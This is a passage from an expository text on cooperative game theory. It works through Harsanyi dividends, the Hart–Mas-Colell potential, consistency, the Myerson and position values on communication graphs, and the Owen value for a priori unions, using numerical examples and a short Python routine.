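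A formula can also be correct for all small coalitions and wrong for larger ones. The formula [v(T) + Σ v(i)]/2 is correct for single players and pairs in any game, because their potentials do not include the dividends of larger coalitions. In the workshop game, it gives the grand coalition a potential of 60, so the payoffs would be 60, 45 and 30, a total of 135. The formula fails here because the three-player coalition has a dividend of 30.

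The formula can sometimes be checked for every coalition at once. In the painting game, a few lines of algebra cover more than a billion coalitions because only the number of buyers and the presence of the seller matter. When this isn't possible, a program can test the formula on randomly chosen coalitions. A single failure rules the formula out, though it could pass every test and still be wrong.

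### Weighted values and rules that are not efficient

A weighted Shapley value also has a potential, but its definition includes the players' weights wᵢ. Hart's 1994 chapter defines this weighted potential for games in which players cannot freely transfer payoff to one another. For TU-games, the condition becomes Σ wᵢ[P(N) − P(N∖i)] = v(N), and each player receives wᵢ[P(N) − P(N∖i)]. Solving for P(N) gives

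P(N) = [v(N) + Σ wᵢ P(N∖i)] / Σ wᵢ

If player 1 in the workshop game has weight 2 and the others have weight 1, then P(12) = 60/3 = 20, P(13) = 30/3 = 10 and P(23) = 0. For the grand coalition, P(123) = (120 + 2 × 0 + 10 + 20)/4 = 37.5. Player 1 gets 2 × 37.5 = 75, player 2 gets 37.5 − 10 = 27.5 and player 3 gets 37.5 − 20 = 17.5. Dividing the dividends in proportion to the weights gives the same payoffs.

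Many more rules have a potential in the original, unweighted sense if their payoffs need not add up to v(N). Abe and Nakada include the semivalues, which average a player's marginal contributions with weights that depend only on coalition size. For the Banzhaf value, the potential is the sum of all the worths divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹. In the workshop game this is (60 + 30 + 0 + 120)/4 = 52.5. The divisor, which is easy to forget to change, falls to 2 for the two-player subgames, so their potentials are 0, 15 and 30. Subtracting these from 52.5 gives 52.5, 37.5 and 22.5, the Banzhaf payoffs found earlier.

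A rule can have a potential without being additive. Abe and Nakada give the example of a rule that squares all the worths and then takes the Shapley value. Under this rule, doubling every worth in a game multiplies the payoffs by four rather than by two, as additivity requires.

Every rule with an unweighted potential, including this one, is the Shapley value of a modified game. In the modified game, each coalition T is worth the total that the rule allocates in the subgame on T. Abe and Nakada credit this result to 1997 papers by Sánchez and by Calvo and Santos. For the Banzhaf value in the workshop game, only the worth of the grand coalition changes, from 120 to 112.5. The potential of the modified game is (112.5 + 30 + 15 + 0)/3 = 52.5. If a rule is efficient, the modified game is the original game, so the Shapley value is the only efficient rule with an unweighted potential.

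We can test whether a rule has such a potential without finding it, by checking whether, for any two players i and j, i loses as much when j leaves as j loses when i leaves. Roger Myerson introduced this property, called balanced contributions, in 1980. As Casajus and colleagues recount, he proved that the Shapley value is the only efficient rule that satisfies it. In the workshop game, player 1's Shapley value falls by 40 (from 55 to 15) if player 2 leaves, and player 2's also falls by 40 (from 40 to 0) if player 1 leaves. Under the weighted rule above, player 1 loses 75 − 20 = 55 and player 2 loses 27.5, in proportion to their weights of 2 and 1.

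### Consistency

Suppose player 3 takes a payoff of 25 and leaves, and the other two want to share what remains. They could define a two-player game, called a reduced game, and apply the same rule to it. A rule is consistent if the remaining players always get the same payoffs in the reduced game as in the original. Whether a rule is consistent depends on the definition of the reduced game.

In Hart and Mas-Colell's version, a coalition S can still use the departing player j, but must pay j what the rule gives j in the subgame on S and j. If player 3 leaves the workshop game, the new worths are

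- 30 − 15 = 15 for player 1
- 0 − 0 = 0 for player 2
- 120 − 25 = 95 for both

The surplus over what the two players earn alone is 95 − 15 − 0 = 80. Splitting it equally gives player 1 a payoff of 15 + 40 = 55 and player 2 a payoff of 40, as in the original game.

The guess-and-check procedure proves that this works in every game. The guess for the potential of the reduced game is P(S ∪ {j}) − P({j}), where P is the potential of the original game. It is 0 when S is empty. When a member i leaves S, the guess falls by i's Shapley value in the subgame on S ∪ {j}. These values sum to the worth of S in the reduced game, because that worth is what remains of the worth of S ∪ {j} after j receives its Shapley value in the subgame. The guess is therefore the potential of the reduced game. Removing i from the full reduced game lowers this potential by P(N) − P(N∖i), so i's payoff is the same as in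 the original game.

Mas-Colell and Hart's paper also shows that the Shapley value is the only consistent rule that splits the surplus equally in every two-player game. If the players instead split the surplus in proportion to fixed weights, consistency leads to the weighted Shapley values. With weights 2, 1 and 1, player 3 leaves the workshop game with 17.5. In the reduced game, player 1 alone is worth 20, player 2 alone is worth 0, and the two together are worth 102.5, so the surplus is 82.5. Player 1 gets two thirds of it, for a total of 20 + 55 = 75, and player 2 gets the remaining 27.5.

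An older reduced game by Sobolev (1975) uses only the departing player's payoff in the full game, so no subgames have to be solved first. The departing player joins one of the n − 1 others at random. Each coalition's worth in the reduced game is its expected worth, after subtracting the departing player's payoff if that player has joined it. When player 3 leaves the workshop game with 25, player 1 alone is worth (30 − 25)/2 + 0/2 = 2.5, player 2 alone is worth (0 − 25)/2 + 0/2 = −12.5, and the two together are worth 95. The surplus over their individual worths is 105, and splitting it equally again gives 55 and 40.

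Rules that are not efficient need different reduced games. Ruiz (1999), in *On the consistency of the Banzhaf semivalue*, constructs one for the Banzhaf value that closely resembles Hart and Mas-Colell's. Dragan (1998) proves a similar result for semivalues in general. *Consistency and potentials in cooperative TU games* adapts Sobolev's reduced game to all rules that have a potential.

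## Values for games restricted by a graph

Dividends and the potential also give the Myerson value if one applies them to the game restricted by the graph, which Myerson introduced in *Graphs and Cooperation in Games* (1977). If L is the set of links, this restricted game vᴸ has the worths

vᴸ(S) = Σ v(C), summed over the components C of S

Suppose the players of the workshop game are connected by the path 1–2–3, with links 12 and 23. Players 1 and 3 have no link, so without player 2 they earn v(1) + v(3) = 0 instead of 30. All other worths stay the same.

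| Coalition | v | Dividend in v | vᴸ | Dividend in vᴸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 13 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 123 | 120 | 30 | 120 | 60 |

Players 1 and 2 each get 60/2 + 60/3 = 50, and player 3 gets 60/3 = 20. The Myerson value is (50, 50, 20), compared with a Shapley value of (55, 40, 25) when all players can communicate directly. Player 2 gains 10 because it connects the other two.

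An easy mistake is to look for components in the whole graph instead of inside the coalition. A program that did this would leave v(13) at 30 and return the Shapley value of v.

### Disconnected coalitions have zero dividends

The coalition 13 is disconnected on the path, and its dividend in vᴸ is zero. In any graph-restricted game, every disconnected coalition has a dividend of zero. Van den Brink and colleagues cite a 1986 paper by Guillermo Owen, among others, for this result.

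We can prove by induction on size that every disconnected coalition S has a zero dividend in vᴸ. The restricted worth of S equals the sum of its components' worths. The worth of S is the sum of the dividends of all coalitions inside S, while the components' worths include only the dividends of coalitions that lie inside a single component. The dividends of coalitions with members in two or more components of S must therefore add up to zero. All of these coalitions are disconnected, and S is one of them. If S has two members, it is the only one, so its dividend is zero. If S is larger, the others are smaller disconnected coalitions, whose dividends are zero by the induction hypothesis, so the dividend of S is zero too.

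The restricted game is therefore a linear combination of the unanimity games of connected coalitions only. Bilbao (2003), in *Cooperative Games under Augmenting Systems*, credits Owen with showing that these unanimity games form a basis of the graph-restricted games. This can greatly reduce the number of dividends to compute, since a line of 30 players has only 465 connected coalitions. A nonzero dividend for a disconnected coalition indicates an error in the computation, most likely in finding the components.

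### Moving the dividends on a tree

On a tree, one can get the dividends of vᴸ from those of v without computing any restricted worths. A tree has exactly one path between any two players, so a connected coalition containing T must contain everyone on the paths between members of T. These players form the smallest connected coalition containing T, which van den Brink and colleagues call the connected hull of T.

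Now restrict the unanimity game u_T to the tree. A coalition S earns 1 if all of T lies in one component of S, and this happens exactly when S contains the hull of T. So the restricted version of u_T is the unanimity game of the hull. Restricting a sum of games gives the sum of the restricted games, and v is the sum of the games Δ(T)u_T. This gives a simple rule: *move each dividend of v to the hull of its coalition, add up what arrives at each connected coalition, and divide it equally among the members.*

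In the workshop game, coalitions 12, 23 and 123 are already connected, so they keep their dividends. The hull of 13 is 123, so the dividend of 30 from coalition 13 is added to the 30 that coalition 123 already has. The resulting dividends are again 60 for coalition 12 and 60 for coalition 123.

The rule also works for a graph made of several separate trees. If T has members in more than one tree, no connected coalition contains it, and its dividend disappears. The payoffs within each component still add up to that component's worth. This property, called component efficiency, replaces ordinary efficiency in network games, because the components' worths may add up to less than v(N).

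The rule is especially quick to apply when all gains come from pairs of players. The hull of a pair is the path between them, so if the path has t links, everyone on it, including the two at the ends, gets 1/(t + 1) of the pair's gain. Tang and Ogaku (2025), in *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games*, prove this as a lemma and use it to measure the bargaining power of people in a conversation. In their game, two people at distance t create a gain of δᵗ in each direction, or 2δᵗ in total, where δ is between 0 and 1.

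Consider a star with one hub and k leaves. Each hub–leaf pair has a gain of 2δ and splits it two ways. Each pair of leaves has a gain of 2δ², which it splits three ways with the hub. A leaf belongs to k − 1 pairs of leaves, and the hub lies between all k(k − 1)/2 of them, so

- the hub gets kδ + k(k − 1)δ²/3
- each leaf gets δ + 2(k − 1)δ²/3

Tang and Ogaku give these formulas. With four leaves and δ = 1/2, the hub gets 2 + 1 = 3 and each leaf gets 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. The total is 7, which equals the sum of the gains from the four hub–leaf pairs, at 1 each, and the six pairs of leaves, at 1/2 each.

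### Cycles and inclusion–exclusion

On a graph with a cycle, there may be no single smallest connected coalition containing T. Suppose four players form a ring with links 12, 23, 34 and 14, and only players 1 and 3 together create a gain, so that v = u₁₃. They can connect through player 2 or player 4, so both 123 and 134 are minimal connecting coalitions. Each is connected and contains players 1 and 3, but removing any member would break one of these conditions.

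A coalition earns 1 in the restricted game if it contains at least one of the two. The sum u₁₂₃ + u₁₃₄ has the right worth everywhere except for the grand coalition, which it counts twice. Correcting for this gives

vᴸ = u₁₂₃ + u₁₃₄ − u₁₂₃₄

Players 1 and 3 each get 1/3 + 1/3 − 1/4 = 5/12, and players 2 and 4 each get 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. Without the link between players 1 and 4, the graph would be a line, and players 1, 2 and 3 would get 1/3 each.

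In general, let C₁, …, Cᵣ be the minimal connecting coalitions of T. The restricted version of u_T is

1 − (1 − u_C₁)(1 − u_C₂) ⋯ (1 − u_Cᵣ)

where a 1 by itself stands for the game in which every non-empty coalition earns 1. A product of two unanimity games is the unanimity game of the union of their coalitions, because a coalition earns 1 in both games only if it contains both coalitions. Expanding the formula therefore gives one term for each non-empty selection of the Cs. The term is the unanimity game of their union, with a plus sign if the selection has an odd number of coalitions and a minus sign if it has an even number. Gavilán, Manuel and Martín (2025), in *A position value for multigraphs*, prove the corresponding formula for sets of links.

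When different selections have the same union, their signs must be added. Suppose player 1 can reach player 4 through 2 or 3, and player 4 can reach player 7 through 5 or 6. The pair 17 then has four minimal connecting coalitions, each containing players 1, 4 and 7, one of players 2 and 3, and one of players 5 and 6. The union is all seven players for two of the selections of two coalitions, all four selections of three, and the one selection of four, so the coefficient of the grand coalition is −2 + 4 − 1 = 1. With r minimal coalitions there are 2ʳ − 1 selections, so this method suits graphs with few alternative routes.

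Another formula avoids looking for minimal connecting coalitions. Bilbao credits it to Hamiache for graphs and extends it to more general families of coalitions. For a connected coalition C,

Δᴸ(C) = Σ (−1)^(|C|−|S|) v(S)

The sum runs over the connected coalitions S contained in C for which every other member of C is linked to someone in S. For the workshop game on the path, the qualifying coalitions for C = 123 are 123, 12, 23 and 2. Player 1 alone does not qualify, because player 3 is not linked to player 1. The signed sum is 120 − 60 − 0 + 0 = 60, as before. On the ring with v = u₁₃, the only qualifying coalitions for C = 1234 with nonzero worth are 123, 134 and 1234, so the grand coalition's dividend is −1 − 1 + 1 = −1.

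### The potential of the restricted game

The potential of the workshop game on the path follows from the usual recursion with the restricted worths. It is 60/2 = 30 for coalition 12 and 0 for the other two pairs, so

P(123) = (120 + 30 + 0 + 0)/3 = 50

Players 1 and 2 each get 50 − 0 = 50, and player 3 gets 50 − 30 = 20.

The zero-dividend result shortens this recursion for larger networks. A potential is the sum, over all coalitions, of each coalition's dividend divided by its size, and disconnected coalitions add nothing to it. The potential of a disconnected coalition is therefore the sum of its components' potentials, so a program needs to store potentials only for connected coalitions. In *El Potencial de Hart y Mas-Colell para Juegos Restringidos Por Grafos*, Bilbao Arrese and López Vázquez (1996) study a recursive procedure for this potential and apply the Myerson value to voting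 power in the Spanish and Andalusian parliaments. They credit Winter with showing that the Myerson value admits a potential.

For a connected coalition C, the recursion has three steps:

1. Remove each member of C in turn, and split the players who remain into components.
2. Add up the potentials of all these components over all the removals.
3. Add v(C), and divide by the number of members of C.

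Suppose four players stand in a line and every pair that can communicate gains 1 from exchanging messages. A connected coalition of s players is then worth s(s − 1)/2. A single player has a potential of 0 and two neighbours have a potential of 1/2. In a connected coalition of three, removing either end leaves a pair, and removing the middle player leaves two single players. The potential is (3 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 0)/3 = 4/3. For all four players, removing an end leaves a connected three, while removing an inner player leaves one single player and one pair:

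P(1234) = (6 + 4/3 + 4/3 + 1/2 + 1/2)/4 = 29/12

Each player at an end gets 29/12 − 4/3 = 13/12, and each inner player gets 29/12 − 1/2 = 23/12. Under the path-sharing rule, player 1, who is at an end, also gets 13/12, the sum of half the gain of the pair 12, a third of the gain of 13 and a quarter of the gain of 14.

In the following program, `nbr[i]` holds the neighbours of player i as binary digits, in the same way as the coalitions.

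```python
from functools import cache

def components(S):
    parts = []
    while S:
        C, old = S & -S, 0      # start with one player of S
        while C != old:         # add neighbours until nothing changes
            old = C
            for i in range(n):
                if C & (1 << i):
                    C |= nbr[i] & S
        parts.append(C)
        S &= ~C
    return parts

@cache
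def P(C):                       # C must be connected
    members = [i for i in range(n) if C & (1 << i)]
    rest = sum(P(D) for i in members for D in components(C ^ (1 << i)))
    return (v[C] + rest) / len(members)

full = 2**n - 1                 # for a connected graph
payoff = [P(full) - sum(P(D) for D in components(full ^ (1 << i)))
          for i in range(n)]
```

The program looks up only the worths of connected coalitions, so `v` can be a dictionary that leaves out the others. If the graph is disconnected, each component is a separate problem.

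Bilbao also gives a formula for the potential without recursion. Let s be the number of players in a connected coalition S, and let m be the number of its outside neighbours, the players who are not in S but have a link to a member. Then

P(N) = Σ [(s − 1)! m! / (s + m)!] × v(S), summed over all connected S

On the path, coalition 12 has one outside neighbour and a weight of 1/6, and the grand coalition has no outside neighbours and a weight of 1/3. The potential is therefore 60/6 + 120/3 = 50.

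A matching formula gives the payoffs. For player i, it adds (s − 1)! m!/(s + m)! times v(S) for every connected S that contains i, and subtracts s!(m − 1)!/(s + m)! times v(S) for every connected S that has i as an outside neighbour. These weights are probabilities in a random order of arrival. The first is the probability that S becomes a component when i arrives, which requires the other members of S to come before i and all the outside neighbours to come after. The second is the probability that i's arrival merges a component S into a larger one. For player 3 on the path, the formula adds 120/3 = 40 for the grand coalition and subtracts 60/3 = 20 for coalition 12, which gives a payoff of 20.

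Bilbao points out that these formulas make it unnecessary to build the restricted game. He estimates that building it takes about 3ⁿ steps, because one goes through all the feasible subsets of every coalition. This estimate is too high for a graph, where one can find the components of a coalition in at most about n² steps by following the links, so the total is of order n²·2ⁿ.

### Fairness

Adding the link 13 to the path gives a triangle. All coalitions are then connected, the restricted game is v itself, and the Myerson value is the Shapley value:

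| Links | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 23 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| 12, 23, 13 | 55 | 40 | 25 | 55 |
| Change | +5 | −10 | +5 | +5 |

Players 1 and 3 each gain 5 from their new link. Myerson called a rule fair if adding a link always changes the payoffs of the two players it connects by the same amount, and he proved that his value is the only fair rule that satisfies component efficiency.

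The potential gives a short proof of fairness. Player i's payoff is P(N) − P(N∖i). A link between i and j does not affect P(N∖i), because the subgame without i does not contain the link. The link therefore changes i's payoff by as much as it changes P(N). The same argument applies to j, so both payoffs change by the same amount, which is 55 − 50 = 5 in the example. Calculating how much a proposed link would change either player's payoff therefore requires only the potential of the grand coalition with and without the link.

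At most one rule is both fair and component-efficient. Suppose two such rules disagree on some graph, and among the graphs where they disagree, we consider one with as few links as possible. If we remove any link ij, the rules agree on the remaining graph. Under each rule, fairness requires that restoring the link change the payoffs of i and j by the same amount. The difference between the two rules' payoffs is therefore the same for i as for j, and, following the links, the same for every player in a component. By component efficiency, both rules distribute the same total within each component, so the difference is zero, which contradicts the assumption that the rules disagree.

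Many games are superadditive, meaning that two coalitions without common members always earn at least as much together as they do apart. In these games, a new link never lowers any restricted worth. The potential is a sum of worths with positive weights, so it cannot fall either, and neither can the payoffs of the two players who form the link. Other players' payoffs can fall, as player 2's loss of 10 shows.

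*On the Stability of Cooperation Structures* studies a game in which players choose their links and receive the Myerson value of the resulting graph. The game has a potential, meaning a function that changes by the same amount as the payoff of any player who changes strategy, and this potential is equivalent to that of Hart and Mas-Colell. This fits the argument above, which also works if a player changes several links at once. The paper also shows that players who keep making the best available choice can get stuck at a stable graph even though another graph would be better for some of them and worse for none.

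A more basic objection is that the Myerson value considers only parts of the present network. *Allocation Rules for Network Games* (2003) argues that a rule should also take account of other networks that the players could form. On the path, player 3 gets 20 whether a link to player 1 would be easy or impossible to add. If it would be easy, player 3 could reasonably ask for more, and player 2 would have trouble defending a payoff of 50.

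### The link game and the position value

A different approach is to value the links first and then pay the players for the links they have. The position value does this. It goes back to a 1988 thesis by Meessen and to Borm, Owen and Tijs (1992), in *On the position value for communication situations*. The computation has three steps:

1. Build the link game, in which the players are the links. The worth r(E) of a set of links E is what all the players of the original game earn when only those links exist.
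2. Compute the Shapley value of each link.
3. Give half of it to each of the two players whom the link joins.

With no links, every player is alone, so r(∅) is the sum of the single players' worths. A game must assign 0 to the empty set, so the definition assumes that single players earn nothing. If they do earn something, one can subtract their worths from v as an additive game, compute the position value of the remaining game, and then add each player's own worth to that player's payoff.

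For the workshop game on the path, link 12 alone earns 60, link 23 alone earns 0, and the two together earn 120. The dividends of the link game are 60 for link 12 and 60 for the pair of links. Link 12 gets 60 + 30 = 90 and link 23 gets 30. The position value is therefore 45 for player 1, 45 + 15 = 60 for player 2, and 15 for player 3.

One can also skip step 2 and divide the link game's dividends directly. If a set of links E has the dividend Δ(E), each link in E gets Δ(E)/|E|, and the players at its two ends get half of that each. A player with d links in E therefore gets a fraction d/(2|E|) of Δ(E).

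On a graph without cycles, the position value can be computed without the link game. Suppose a connected coalition C has a dividend in Myerson's restricted game. The links inside C form a tree, so removing any of them would disconnect C. The link game therefore has the same dividend on the set of all links inside C. The formula above then gives each member a share of this dividend proportional to the number of links the member has inside C. Van den Brink and colleagues prove that the position value equals this degree rule on all cycle-free graphs.

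| Coalition | Restricted dividend | Links inside it per player | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60 | 1, 1 | 30 | 30 | |
| 123 | 60 | 1, 2, 1 | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| Sum | 120 | | **45** | **60** | **15** |

Only links inside the coalition count. Player 2 has two links in the graph but only one inside coalition 12, so players 1 and 2 split that coalition's dividend equally.

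### The position value on a graph with a cycle

An example that van den Brink and colleagues take from Borm, Owen and Tijs shows how cycles change the calculation. It has four players and the links 12, 13, 14 and 24. The game is u₁₂₃, so players 1, 2 and 3 earn 1 if they can all communicate.

Player 3's only link, 13, is always necessary. Players 1 and 2 can connect either directly or through player 4. So there are two minimal sets of links, {12, 13} and {13, 14, 24}, and inclusion–exclusion gives three dividends, 1 for each of these sets and −1 for the set of all four links.

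| Link | From {12, 13} | From {13, 14, 24} | From all four | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1/2 | | −1/4 | 3/12 |
| 13 | 1/2 | 1/3 | −1/4 | 7/12 |
| 14 | | 1/3 | −1/4 | 1/12 |
| 24 | | 1/3 | −1/4 | 1/12 |

Player 1 gets half of the first three links, which is 11/24. Player 2 gets half of links 12 and 24, or 4/24. Player 3 gets 7/24 and player 4 gets 2/24.

The Myerson value is much easier to compute here. Coalition 123 is connected by itself, so the restricted game is still u₁₂₃ and the payoffs are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0).

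The degree rule gives a third answer, (1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0), because the only dividend belongs to coalition 123, in which player 1 has two links and players 2 and 3 have one each. Van den Brink and colleagues study this rule as a separate solution, the Harsanyi degree solution. On a graph with a cycle, it generally differs from the position value, so a program that uses the degree rule to compute the position value should first check that the graph has no cycles.

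A link can change the position value even if it leaves Myerson's restricted game unchanged, because a link is superfluous in the link game only if it adds nothing to *any* set of other links. Van den Brink and colleagues consider a seller, player 1, who can trade with only one of two buyers. If we scale up the gains in their example, trade with player 2 is worth 12 and trade with player 3 is worth 24. With links 12 and 13, the position value is (12, 3, 9). They then add link 23 between the buyers, call it superfluous, and conclude that the position value stays the same. The new link does not change Myerson's restricted game, but it does change the link game, which assigns a worth to every set of links. With link 12 alone, the seller can trade only with player 2 and the total is 12. Adding link 23 connects player 3 to the seller and raises the total to 24. Links 12, 13 and 23 have Shapley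 values of 8, 14 and 2, so the position value becomes (11, 5, 8).

### What speaks for each value

Wiese gives the usual argument for the position value. On the path 1–2–3, suppose that all three players are needed to earn 1. The Myerson value gives each player 1/3, which does not reflect that player 2 connects the other two. The position value gives each link 1/2, because both are equally necessary, and splits that share equally between the link's two players. The players therefore get (1/4, 1/2, 1/4).

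The Myerson value does reward intermediaries in another way. When the link 13 is missing, player 2's payoff in the workshop game rises from 40 to 50 because the dividend of coalition 13 moves to a coalition that includes player 2. The two values differ in how they divide a dividend once it has moved, and on cycle-free graphs this is their only difference. Van den Brink and colleagues' characterizations show that both values satisfy the same kinds of properties on these graphs, one with equal shares and the other with shares by degree. The choice then depends on whether a player who maintains three links should get more of a joint gain than a player who maintains one. The player with three links probably should if links are costly to maintain or if the purpose is to pay for the network itself.

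The case for the Myerson value is stronger on graphs with cycles. It equals the Shapley value when every pair of players is linked, whereas the position value generally does not. In the workshop game on the triangle, the links 12, 13 and 23 have Shapley values of 55, 40 and 25. The players' Shapley values happen to be the same numbers, but the position value is (47.5, 40, 32.5). Adding link 13 to the path to form the triangle raises player 1's payoff by 2.5 and player 3's by 17.5, so the position value is not fair in Myerson's sense.

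The position value can also give a positive payoff to players who aren't needed to create any gain. Suppose players 1 and 2 together create a gain of 1, player 3 adds nothing, and all three are directly linked to one another. The position value gives player 3 a payoff of 1/6, while the Myerson value gives 0. Van den Brink and colleagues prove that every graph with a cycle allows a case of this kind. Whether this counts against the position value depends on the application, because the detour through player 3 is useful only if the direct link might fail.

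Each value has a pair of properties that determines it. Slikker's *A characterization of the position value* (2005) showed that component efficiency and balanced link contributions determine the position value. Balanced link contributions means that, for any two players i and j, i's total loss from removing each of j's links separately equals j's total loss from removing each of i's links separately. On the path, player 1's payoff of 45 falls to 0 without link 12 and to 30 without link 23, so player 1's losses from removing player 2's links total 45 + 15 = 60. Player 1 has only link 12, and player 2 loses 60 when it is removed. The Myerson value satisfies a similar condition in which a player loses all links at once. If player 3 loses all links, player 1's Myerson payoff falls from 50 to 30, and if player 1 loses all links, player 3's falls from 20 to 0.

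The Myerson value can result from bargaining as well as from a list of properties. *Bargaining in Networks and the Myerson Value* describes a procedure in which linked players agree on the difference between their payoffs. This procedure leads to the Myerson value if the graph is a tree and the game is strictly convex, which means roughly that players add more to larger coalitions. These conditions cover only a narrow class of cases.

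### Several links, one-way links and conferences

When two players have more than one link, the computation requires a rule for how the links work together. Gavilán and colleagues distinguish links in series, where contact requires all of them, from links in parallel, where any one is enough. In their example, links a and b connect players 1 and 2, link c connects players 2 and 3, and every pair that can communicate yields a gain of 1.

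In series, the link game has dividends of 1 for {c}, {a, b} and {a, b, c}. In parallel, it has seven nonzero dividends, because players 1 and 2 have two minimal sets of links, {a} and {b}, and so do players 1 and 3, with {a, c} and {b, c}. The position values are as follows, with an ordinary path for comparison:

| Connection between players 1 and 2 | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
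| One link | 9/12 | 18/12 | 9/12 |
| Two links in series | 10/12 | 18/12 | 8/12 |
| Two links in parallel | 8/12 | 18/12 | 10/12 |

A second link in parallel makes the connection safer but lowers player 1's payoff, because either link can replace the other. A second link in series does the opposite. The Myerson value stays at (10/12, 16/12, 10/12) in all three cases, since the same players can communicate. This makes it unsuitable for paying the owners of the links, such as the communication providers that Gavilán and colleagues want to pay. Gavilán and colleagues also allow links with limited capacity, and then the payoffs can add up to less than the component's worth.

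If links run in one direction only, the definition of a connected coalition changes. In *A Family of Position Values for Directed Communication Situations* (Gavilán, Manuel and van den Brink, 2022), players can cooperate only if they form a directed path. The link game becomes a game on arrows, and the players at the start and end of an arrow may get different shares of its value, as long as the split is the same for all arrows.

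To model contacts that need more than two people, *Conference Structures and Fair Allocation Rules* (Myerson, 1980) replaces links with conferences of any size and requires each conference to benefit all its members equally. Under the position value, each member of a conference with k members gets 1/k of its Shapley value, instead of half. *Characterizations of the position value for hypergraph communication situations* (Shan and Zhang, 2016) gives an example with six players and the conferences {1,4}, {2,5}, {3,6} and {4,5,6}. Players 1, 2 and 3 earn 1 if they can all communicate, which takes all four conferences, so each conference has a value of 1/4. Player 1 gets half the value of {1,4}, or 1/8. Player 4 gets the other half and a third of the value of {4,5,6}, or 1/8 + 1/12 = 5/24. The Myerson value gives each of the six players 1/6, because the only connected coalition that contains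 players 1, 2 and 3 is the grand coalition.

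## Values for games restricted by unions

The word "union" has two meanings in cooperative game theory, and they lead to different computations. A priori unions partition the players into groups, such as the parties in a parliament, before any sharing takes place. A union stable system is a family of feasible coalitions in which, whenever two coalitions share a player, their union (the coalition of all their members) is also feasible. The survey *The core of games on ordered structures and graphs* (2013) sets partitions apart from the other structures it covers, because they come from the study of coalition formation and do not by themselves determine which coalitions are feasible.

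### Two rules for a priori unions

Robert Aumann and Jacques Drèze (1974) proposed giving each player the Shapley value of the subgame on that player's union. In terms of dividends, their rule divides Δ(T) equally among the members of T if T lies inside one union, and drops it otherwise.

Guillermo Owen (1977) keeps every dividend. His rule divides Δ(T) equally among the unions that T touches, meaning those with at least one member in T. It then divides each union's part equally among the members of T in that union. He, Shan and Zhou (2025), in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*, give the formula

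Owᵢ(v) = Σ Δ(T) / (m_T × |T ∩ B(i)|), summed over all T that contain i

where m_T is the number of unions that T touches and B(i) is the union of player i.

Suppose players 1 and 2 of the workshop game form a union and player 3 stays alone. The payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3 are:

| Coalition | Dividend | Aumann–Drèze | Owen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60 | 30, 30, 0 | 30, 30, 0 |
| 13 | 30 | dropped | 15, 0, 15 |
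| 123 | 30 | dropped | 7.5, 7.5, 15 |
| Sum | 120 | **30, 30, 0** | **52.5, 37.5, 30** |

An easy mistake is to divide by the size of the whole union instead of the number of its members in T. For coalition 13, this would give player 1 only 7.5, and the payoffs would add up to 112.5 instead of 120.

Van den Brink and van der Laan (2001) explain in *A Class of Consistent Share Functions For Games in Coalition Structure* that the Aumann–Drèze value assumes that the grand coalition does not form and that players are content to cooperate within their unions. The payoffs therefore add up to the unions' total worth, which is 60 here. The Owen value assumes that the grand coalition does form and that the unions act as pressure groups bargaining over v(N).

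A weakness of the Aumann–Drèze value is that it ignores what players could earn outside their union. In the game with one painting and 29 buyers, if the seller forms a union with one buyer, each of the two gets 30, even though the other 28 buyers would willingly take that buyer's place.

The Owen value is also the average of a player's marginal contributions over the orders of arrival in which the members of each union arrive consecutively. In the example this rules out 1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1. Player 1 adds 0, 60, 30 and 120 in the remaining four orders, for an average of 52.5. Wiese uses this description to explain how the value divides a dividend. The last member of T to arrive is equally likely to come from any union with members in T, and equally likely to be any of T's members in that union.

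### Computing the Owen value in two steps

Taking the Shapley value twice also gives the Owen value. The first step uses the quotient game, in which the players are the unions and a set of unions is worth what all their members earn together. In the example, the union {1,2} alone is worth 60, player 3 alone is worth 0, and both together are worth 120. The Shapley value of this game is 90 for the union and 30 for player 3. He et al. credit Winter (1992) with verifying that the Owen payoffs in each union add up to the union's Shapley value in the quotient game, which is a useful way to check a computation.

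The second step divides the union's 90 between its members. Calvo and Gutiérrez (2013), in *The Shapley-Solidarity Value for Games with a Coalition Structure*, describe Owen's internal game, which assigns to each part S of a union the amount S would get in the quotient game if the rest of the union left. Players 1 and 3 can earn 30 together and nothing alone, so player 1 is worth 15 in the internal game. Player 2 is worth 0 because players 2 and 3 earn nothing together. Players 1 and 2 split the remaining 90 − 15 − 0 = 75 equally, so player 1 receives 52.5 in total and player 2 receives 37.5.

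These two steps need fewer worths than an ordinary Shapley value does, because they use only coalitions made up of whole unions and part of at most one other union. If 30 players form five unions of six, there are 4,991 such coalitions, out of more than a billion in all. Computing all the dividends first would therefore be wasteful unless most of them are known to be zero. The saving disappears when every player is a separate union or when all players are in one union, and in both cases the Owen value equals the Shapley value.

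One can change the rule in either step. Calvo and Gutiérrez's Shapley–solidarity value keeps the Shapley value between unions but uses the solidarity value to divide each union's payoff among its members. The solidarity value replaces a player's own marginal contribution to a coalition with the average marginal contribution of all the coalition's members. Suppose players 1 and 2 together earn 1, and player 2 is in a union with player 3, who adds nothing. The Owen value gives players 1 and 2 a half each. The Shapley–solidarity value still gives player 1 a half, but gives player 2 3/8 and player 3 1/8. Calvo and Gutiérrez have in mind groups such as a family with a child, where a positive payoff for an unproductive member seems natural.

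### When a union helps its members

Players 1 and 2 get 90 in total as a union, but their Shapley values add up to 95. Each loses 2.5, and player 3 gains 5. Vidal-Puga (2004), in *Negotiating the Membership*, traces this effect to Harsanyi, who called it the joint-bargaining paradox because a player can do worse as a member of a group than alone. One explanation is that the group counts as a single bargainer, whereas its members would each count if they bargained separately.

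Whether players 1 and 2 gain or lose by forming a union depends on the sign of the dividend they share with player 3. Coalition 123 has a dividend of 30, of which players 1 and 2 would together get two thirds as individuals but get only half as a union. If the dividend were negative, the union would gain, because it would bear half of the loss instead of two thirds.

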